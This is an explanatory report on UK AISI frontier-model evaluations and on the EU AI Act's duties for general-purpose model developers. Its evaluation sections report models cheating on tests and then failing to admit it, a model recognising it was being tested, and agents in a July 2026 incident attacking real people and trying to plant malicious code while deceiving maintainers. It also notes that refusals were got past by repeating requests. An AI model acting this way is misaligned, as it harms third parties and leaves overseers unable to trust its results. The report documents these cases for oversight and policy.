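To track progress over several years, AISI condenses the capture-the-flag results into one figure, the time horizon. It measures each task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so AISI can estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%. This length is the model's 80% time horizon.

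For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 16 minutes, meaning AISI would expect the model to succeed four times in five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The figure measures the expert's working time, not the model's.

A common choice for such a curve is the logistic form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% gives a horizon of h / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A developer can therefore make the same model look several times more capable by quoting the 50% figure instead of the 80% figure.

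In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. The horizon would grow about 2.8 times a year at the slower rate and about 5.9 times at the faster one. After a year, a 16-minute horizon would therefore reach about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

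Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not yet tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months changes little when any single model is left out, ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which is equivalent to growth of about 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. Data from METR, an American non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The two organisations used different tasks and somewhat different models, so their agreement makes it less likely that the fast growth comes from AISI's choice of tasks.

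The current horizon is much harder to measure than the trend. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. When a model solves every task, its success rate never falls to 80%, so its horizon could lie almost anywhere beyond the longest task.

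AISI could produce a figure only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. The limit keeps old and new models comparable but understates what they can do. It probably also understates how fast they are improving, because recent models benefit most from a higher limit. Separate AISI research similarly found that raising the limit changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

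### How far open models trail

Anthropic and OpenAI run their closed models on their own computers, so they can watch for misuse and ban users. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open models take to catch up with closed ones.

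In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The 4-month figure comes from capture-the-flag challenges, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The 7-month figure comes from the cyber range "The Last Ones", on which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the challenges and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the range. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

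AISI considers the capture-the-flag comparison stronger than the one using ranges, because it has many more challenges than ranges. The true lag may be slightly shorter than measured, since AISI did little to get the best out of the open models. But the narrowing doesn't indicate how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models that came before that jump. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish the weights, also trailed the leading closed American models.

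The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times.

### Biology, persuasion and safeguards

AISI publishes much less about chemical and biological misuse, presumably because detailed results could help someone cause harm. One of its public findings concerns open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. Developers can try to make these models safer by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI judged this filtering effective and selective, but warned that its effects might not survive fine-tuning (further training on new data). This is a serious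 limitation for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it.

Persuasion tests need human participants, and AISI has run them on a large scale. Its main study appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In experiments with 19 AI models, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain changed on political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it in how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual generally mattered less.

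The percentages are relative gains. If an ordinary model moved opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% gain would raise that to about 9 points. The researchers also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. However, people in an experiment have agreed to read and reply, while a campaign would first have to get voters to do so.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards.

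### When models cheat on the test

A capability score means little if the model found a way around the task. In July 2026 AISI published a study of this problem, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. For example, a model told to hack a practice target would be cheating if it attacked the computer that runs the test. AISI does not use the word to imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

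Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that the study covered five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five cheated in some runs without being prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, probed the test software for answers and attacked systems other than the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, or about 67 of its 475 runs.

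Chance matters much less with that many runs than with ten. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on 14.1% would be about three percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is how much cheating AISI missed. AISI used another AI model to read the transcripts and flag suspicious actions, and checked this monitor against examples that people had identified. The monitor can still overlook cases, so AISI treats its rates as minimums.

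More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers train their models, so they could in principle reduce it. But a stronger model that cheats just as often may still be more dangerous, because it can find shortcuts that are harder to detect.

Simpler checks did not work well. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked about their behaviour, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more help because it often did not mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning, which shows how the terms of access limit what it can learn.

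Cheating could affect the Mythos results, but AISI says that staff manually review the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, none of them includes undetected cheating. That is reassuring about simple shortcuts, but reviewers could have missed a method they did not recognise. Undetected cheating would make a model look more capable than it is, while a limited token budget makes it look less capable.

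Manual review takes time, and AISI often has little of it before a launch. In the worst case, cheating can make a result unusable. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model may also work out who is testing it. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

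### The incident of July 2026

In one test in the cheating study, AISI had misconfigured the task so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, and AISI strengthened its security. AISI published this account on 21 July 2026, four days before a more serious episode began.

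AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code.

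AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines involved. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It alerted GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, and contacted others affected. It also said it planned an independent review by METR.

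The agents used internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed, so none of them broke out of its sandbox. This makes the incident less alarming as evidence about the models' hacking ability, but more embarrassing for AISI.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in any of their 44 runs.

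These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced one another. A single Mythos 5 agent also took most of the actions, in one sustained effort.

AISI gave several reasons for what happened. The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, which the law firm Pinsent Masons also noted, citing AISI's technical report. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved. It was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

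The misconfigured prompts explain only part of the behaviour. In some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

### Whether the model understood that its targets were real

In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had believed its targets were part of the simulation. If a model attacks real people because it thinks they are simulated, clearer information might correct the mistake. A model that attacks even when told the people are real has a more fundamental problem in its training.

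AISI tested this by replaying the episode. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and let it continue, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. They then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked as often as before. When researchers asked whether the attack would be harmful, the model could answer yes and still go ahead.

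In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often mistook real targets for simulated ones, but it never made the opposite mistake. Ordinary confusion should produce both kinds of error. These errors always favoured continuing, which suggests a bias towards finishing the task. AISI called this "motivated reasoning" and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models.

In Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from a particular point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This is strong evidence that the models behave differently in that situation. It does not mean that Mythos 5 attacks real people in 83% of tasks, because the replays began at a point where the run had already gone wrong.

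Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, and that AISI had run the test without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. These points are more reassuring about ordinary use than about testing and internal research, where staff may have good reasons to switch safeguards off. AISI later saw OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carry out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, so the problem is not confined to one company.

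### The pause and the new controls

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and committed to three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work that week. It described this as the first phase of a longer effort.

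The first change was to tighten control of internet access. AISI had said in August that staff would have to justify giving an agent access, which had previously been allowed by default in cyber ranges. The second was to monitor evaluations as they run, so that AISI can flag or block an action outside the rules. In July, its general security monitoring had detected the data transfers only afterwards.

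Third, AISI changed how it designs tests. It now assumes that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and it limits in advance how much damage the model could do. It also committed to extra checks that each task is set up correctly and has a legitimate solution, which addresses a weakness that appeared in both July episodes.

The pause is also relevant to the September dispute over access, because AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were still on hold when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Even if Anthropic had shared the model that day, AISI could not have run all of those tests on it until about a month later.

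Tighter controls make the test results harder to interpret. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and an agent that cannot freely download tools may score lower than one that can. AISI says it is trying to keep its tests realistic, but a lower score on a range after October 2026 could reflect the new restrictions as well as the model's ability, so comparisons with results such as those for Mythos Preview will need care.

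## What EU law requires of frontier model developers

While AISI tests models itself once a developer agrees to provide them, the AI Act makes the developer responsible for most of that work. A company that offers a frontier model in the EU must evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also be able to prove to the AI Office that it has done so. The main rules are in Articles 51 to 56 of the Act. The Commission's guidelines and the voluntary Code of Practice, both from July 2025, give more detail.

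### Who the rules cover

The rules apply to any provider that places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered, as the European Commission confirms in its questions and answers on the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have the same duties as Mistral AI, a French developer. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before launch, so that the AI Office has a contact who is subject to EU law.

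A company can place a model on the market without selling access to it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also apply when a company builds the model into an AI system, or uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU. The rules appear not to cover a model kept purely for research until the company plans a release. They also appear not to cover a model offered only outside the EU, so the Act probably gave the EU little power over Mythos 5.1 when it launched in the United States.

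The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb for telling GPAI models from narrower ones. A model counts as GPAI if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech could pass 10^23 and still not count, because it does a single task.

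### The compute test

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a GPAI model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for classifying a model as GPAI.

A developer can estimate the figure with a simple formula:

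training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

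This model is 20% above the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, it would have needed 9.6 × 10^24 operations and stayed just below. But the Act counts all computing used for training, including later rounds and, under the guidelines, generating artificial training data. The developer of the 8-trillion-token version could therefore add only about 4% more computing before the presumption applied.

A company can count operations before a model exists, whereas it can test capabilities only afterwards. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could eventually stay under 10^25 operations. The European Commission must update the threshold when the technology makes this necessary. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, but the Act still had the original number as of 27 July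 2026. Any change would take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objected within three months, or six if either asked for more time.

### Notification, exceptions and designation

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Most companies will know well in advance because they have to set aside computing power before starting a large training run, as Pinsent Masons points out, citing the Act's introductory text. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model months before its release, while AISI depends on the developer to mention it. However, the notification does not give the AI Office a copy of the model.

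The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but it must show that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks despite the computing used to train it. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. For example, inefficient training might have left the model well behind the leading ones. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, it rejects the argument and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

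The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria include the model's capabilities, how many people use it and which tools it can operate. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. If a company fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out.

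The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of all general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. But the British government declines to list the models that AISI can test.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. The Commission set this limit because it did not want all of the thousands of companies that adapt models to become providers. If the original model had systemic risk, a company that exceeds this limit takes on the systemic-risk duties for its modified version. If it cannot find out how much computing the original used, it can compare its own computing with a third of the 10^25 threshold instead.

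For the 200-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is 4 × 10^24 operations, or about 3.3 trillion tokens of further training. A business that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses 1.2 × 10^21 operations, one ten-thousandth of the original amount and far below the limit.

This test protects small companies, but the amount of computing a modification uses is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little training, so a company could do that to an open-weight model and publish the result without becoming a provider under this test.

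### What every GPAI provider must do

*Article 53* sets the basic duties, which apply whether or not a model has systemic risk. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and supply it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect copyright owners who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
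- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to produce the documentation for authorities or for other companies, as long as they publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### The additional duties for systemic risk

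Article 55 adds four duties for the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code's safety chapter is mainly about these duties.

The provider must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, as in AISI's anthrax test.

The provider must also assess and reduce any systemic risks to the EU, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. Because this duty covers development, the provider cannot leave its safety work until just before release. The guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

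The provider must document any serious incident and report it to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. In some cases it must also tell national authorities. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

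Finally, the provider must adequately secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could use the model as freely as if it were open.

The Act sets no thresholds for meeting these duties, such as how good at hacking a model may be or how many attacks its safeguards must withstand. It also does not require providers to get a licence before launching a model. How the duties work in practice depends largely on the Code of Practice.

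### The safety framework

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts wrote the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025). The Code was due by 2 May 2025 under *Article 56*, but was published on 10 July.

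A developer that signs the chapter starts by writing a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will assess and control the risks of its models. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office receives a copy within five business days.

In the framework, the company must identify points during development when it will run quick checks on the model, such as after a certain amount of training. It must also define the levels of risk at which it will add protections, and estimate when its models might reach the next level. It must review the framework at least once a year.

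Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for these risks. The law firm BCLP says senior management should have oversight where appropriate, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies must protect whistleblowers.

### The named risks and how developers analyse them

The developer next works out which systemic risks its model could pose. The Code names four that every signatory must examine:

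- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, including making it easier for an attacker to obtain or use such weapons;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated attacks, especially on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, which covers the use of persuasion or deception to distort what large groups or important decision-makers believe or do.

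AISI has studied all four areas. The list is a minimum, and developers also have to consider whether their model creates other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. If a company overlooks one of these other risks, the AI Office will have a harder time showing a breach, because the company first had to judge whether the risk was systemic.

For each risk, the developer describes scenarios in which harm could occur and gathers evidence on how likely and severe they are. Some of this evidence comes from outside the model, such as from research and past incidents. The rest comes from evaluations, which must be at least state of the art. The developer must make a serious effort to get the model's best performance in these evaluations. After launch, the developer must keep monitoring how people use the model.

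### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company then compares the results with the risk levels in its framework. It must define these levels in measurable terms, usually by what a model can do, and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the tests.

AISI's results on "The Last Ones" show why a margin is necessary. A company could, for instance, require stronger protections once a model can take over that simulated network without help. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in ten attempts, but its real success rate could still have been as high as 31%. A company that relied only on those ten failures might leave out protections that the model already needed.

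If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it before going further. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, block dangerous answers or limit who has access. If such measures are not enough, it must withhold the model or, if the model is already available, restrict or withdraw it.

Under the Code, a company sets a Security Goal for protection against theft, which states the attackers it intends to withstand, including its own staff. It then chooses defences to meet that goal. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists among these defences preventing unauthorised network access and protecting the parameters of unreleased models.

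### Outside evaluation

Signatories must also have independent experts evaluate the model. This goes further than the Seoul commitments, under which companies only had to consider outside testing. The evaluators must have enough time, information and access. Where relevant to the test, that access can include a version of the model with few or no safeguards, as AISI needs for its cyber evaluations.

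A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one it has already assessed and is at least as safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable, because few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks at this level, and many of those depend on the developers for access. But it means a shortage of evaluators can leave a model with no outside check before launch.

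### The Model Report

The company must record all of this in a Safety and Security Model Report and give the report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the company considered, the tests it ran and the protections it added. It also contains any reports from outside evaluators and the company's reasons for deciding that the model was safe enough to release.

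The company does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model, because the AI Office does not approve models in advance. The Office can still question the report and use its enforcement powers later. A company that is acting in good faith but runs out of time can send a shorter interim report at launch and the full version up to 15 business days later, so the public may have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete evidence.

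The company has to update its Model Report if something important changes, such as a new way around the safeguards. For its most capable models, it normally sends an update at least every six months. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so most of the detail goes to the AI Office alone.

### Incident reports

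The Act's phrase "without undue delay" is open to interpretation, so the Code sets deadlines. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
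| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must report even if it only has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model was involved. If the problem continues, the company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It then keeps the records for at least five years.

The shortest deadline, two days, is for infrastructure incidents, because other operators may need to protect themselves against the same attack. But two days is little time to establish what a model did, especially if a customer was running it, so first reports will often be incomplete. The greater weakness is that the deadline depends on the company noticing its model's involvement, and the developer of an open-weight model may never hear about it.

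### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the full Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as much smaller European firms. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

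xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that part, but said that other requirements would damage innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, as PPC Land reported in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act.

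No leading Chinese developer is on the list either. The missing companies include DeepSeek and the developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the open-weight models that AISI compared with closed American ones in July 2026. The Code therefore has wide support among companies that can monitor and withdraw their models, but much less among those that publish the weights.

### What signing changes in law

The Act lets a provider that signs the Code rely on it to show that it meets its duties, though signing does not in itself make the provider legally compliant. A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Signatories and non-signatories have the same duties, but signatories know in advance what kind of evidence the Commission expects.

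Following the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would assume it complied with the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, rules out such a presumption in its introductory text and describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised, can provide one. Some early descriptions, including CSET's, overstated the benefit of signing by saying that signatories would get the presumption.

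Signing the Code still has practical advantages. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work, and they can discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Under the guidelines, companies that have not signed should explain how their own measures compare with the Code, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines. The AI Office can therefore end up using the Code to judge the work of a company that rejects it, such as Meta.

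### Objections to the Code

Some companies object to the burden. Google signed the Code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. The paperwork is considerable, and much of it repeats what AISI or the American government may already have asked for.

Writing these reports costs little compared with developing the models, though. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The 1.2 × 10^25 operations in the earlier example would take about 8.3 million chip-hours and cost nearly $17 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. A company with that budget can afford a safety team. The objection about cost will become stronger if computing gets cheaper and the threshold stays where it is, because smaller developers will then cross it. Delay is less of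 a concern, because companies don't have to wait for the AI Office to approve their reports.

Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is harder to dismiss, because the Code often relies on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". The guidelines have a similar problem; the law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the Commission had declined to give an exhaustive method for deciding what counts as a GPAI model or as systemic risk. A company that follows the Code carefully can still not know whether the AI Office will consider its evaluations good enough.

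More precise rules would have become outdated quickly. If a law had required the cyber testing method AISI used in 2023, before it built its cyber ranges, the required tests would now measure very little. This is a good reason to keep testing methods flexible, but a weaker reason to leave the limits on risk so open, since lawmakers could set a limit on harm without prescribing how to test for it.

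The most serious objection is that companies set those limits themselves. Each signatory defines its own risk levels, measures its model against them and decides whether to release it. Rishi Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework applies here too, although the AI Office can now read their assessments. Two developers could make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models while both following their own frameworks.

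Defenders of the Code can reply that a company has to justify its limits to a regulator, which can reject them as inadequate and order changes. Nobody had that power under the Seoul commitments. There was also no agreed scientific basis in 2025 for a single limit, and a poor one could have been useless or impossible to meet. This safeguard depends on the AI Office having the expertise to judge those justifications and being willing to overrule a company that knows its model far better than any official does.

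### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It postponed large parts of the AI Act but gave frontier developers no extra time, although there was some confusion about this. The delays concern high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical care. The Omnibus did not change the 10^25 threshold, the notification rules or the duties of GPAI providers.

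| Date | What begins to apply | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models launched from this date | None |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | Four extra months |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | New |
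| 2 August 2027 | Duties for GPAI models launched before 2 August 2025 | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | Postponed |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed |

For GPAI models, the Omnibus mainly changed the status of codes of practice. The original Act let the Commission approve a voluntary code through a formal legal act and extend it to everyone by giving it general validity across the EU. The Omnibus removed this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its conclusion. It can still impose common rules if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate.

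After the amendment, Article 53 still refers to providers who follow an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. The introductory text of the Omnibus indicates that following a code the Commission has assessed as adequate is enough. The Commission and the member states had already confirmed the current Code as adequate, so signatories should be able to rely on it.

The August 2027 deadline applies only to models released before August 2025, so its importance for frontier models is limited. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the rules became enforceable in 2026 for new models and will become enforceable in 2027 for existing ones. OpenAI's o1, which AISI tested in 2024, gets the extra time, but the Mythos models do not because Anthropic launched them in 2026. Under the guidelines, providers of older models do not have to retrain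 them to make up for past choices where this is impossible, but they must explain what is missing. Many of the closed models from before August 2025 will probably be out of service by the deadline, while copies of the open-weight ones will still be in use.

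## How the AI Office investigates and penalises developers

Until August 2026, if a developer filed its Model Report on time but misjudged the risk, the AI Office could do little except raise it with the company. Enforcement powers under Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act took effect that month. Article 88 gives these powers to the Commission alone, so a national regulator that suspects a GPAI provider of breaking its duties has to ask the Commission to act.

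### Who decides at each step

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the two divide work mostly by seniority. AI Office officials run the inquiry, but a fine requires a formal Commission decision.

| Step | Who acts | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring compliance | AI Office | 89 |
| Structured dialogue with the company | AI Office | 91–93 |
| Request for documents or information | Commission, through the AI Office | 91 |
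| Evaluation of the model | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board of member states | 92 |
| Request to comply, reduce risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Commission | 93 |
| Decision making a company's commitments binding | Commission | 93 |
| Fine | Commission | 101 |
| Review of the fine | EU courts | 101 |

These steps do not have to happen in this order. The Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties without first ordering it to change anything, and many inquiries will probably end long before a fine.

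### How a case begins

Most cases start informally. Since 2025, the European Commission has met providers for technical compliance dialogues, which it calls a "first tool of choice". It expected to hold more after August and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. The Act also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open a structured dialogue before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures.

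The Scientific Panel can alert the office to a risky model, and national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers. The office has also opened three reporting channels, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes.

Article 89 gives downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, a right to complain that the model's developer has broken its duties. They must explain why they qualify, make a reasoned case and sign the form. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office a factual basis for opening an inquiry, though it does not by itself decide whether the developer broke its duties.

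The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. For frontier models this may be the most useful channel, because the evidence that a company skipped a test or kept quiet about an incident is usually inside the company.

Anyone can use the general complaints tool, but it covers finished AI systems, not the duties of GPAI providers. The office may also forward a complaint to a national authority. This leaves some affected parties without a formal route. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but Hugging Face could use the downstream channel against OpenAI only if it also built a system on an OpenAI model. A novelist who suspects a developer of ignoring a copyright opt-out has the same difficulty. Either can still write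 to the AI Office, which can choose to look into the matter.

### Demanding information

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what the company has to supply, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no standard deadline. A company may have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write.

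If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can require the developer to provide access to it. Officials have no power under these articles to enter a developer's offices or question its staff there, so they depend on documents, the model and what insiders tell them.

### Ordering changes, restrictions and recalls

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure. These requests work as orders, because the Commission can fine a company that does not comply.

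The Commission's simplest corrective power is to request that a developer comply with the basic duties, such as publishing a training-data summary or appointing an EU representative. This power covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the additional duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can order a frontier developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. Weak security documents alone would not justify such an order, although the Commission could still fine the company for breaching Article 55. Its power to make a developer fix a dangerous model therefore depends heavily on the AI Office's ability to test one.

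The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act sets only the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The developer of a closed model can comply by switching off access in the EU. An order would have much less effect on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering safety commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter. This spares the company a finding against it and gives the Commission a result without years in court.

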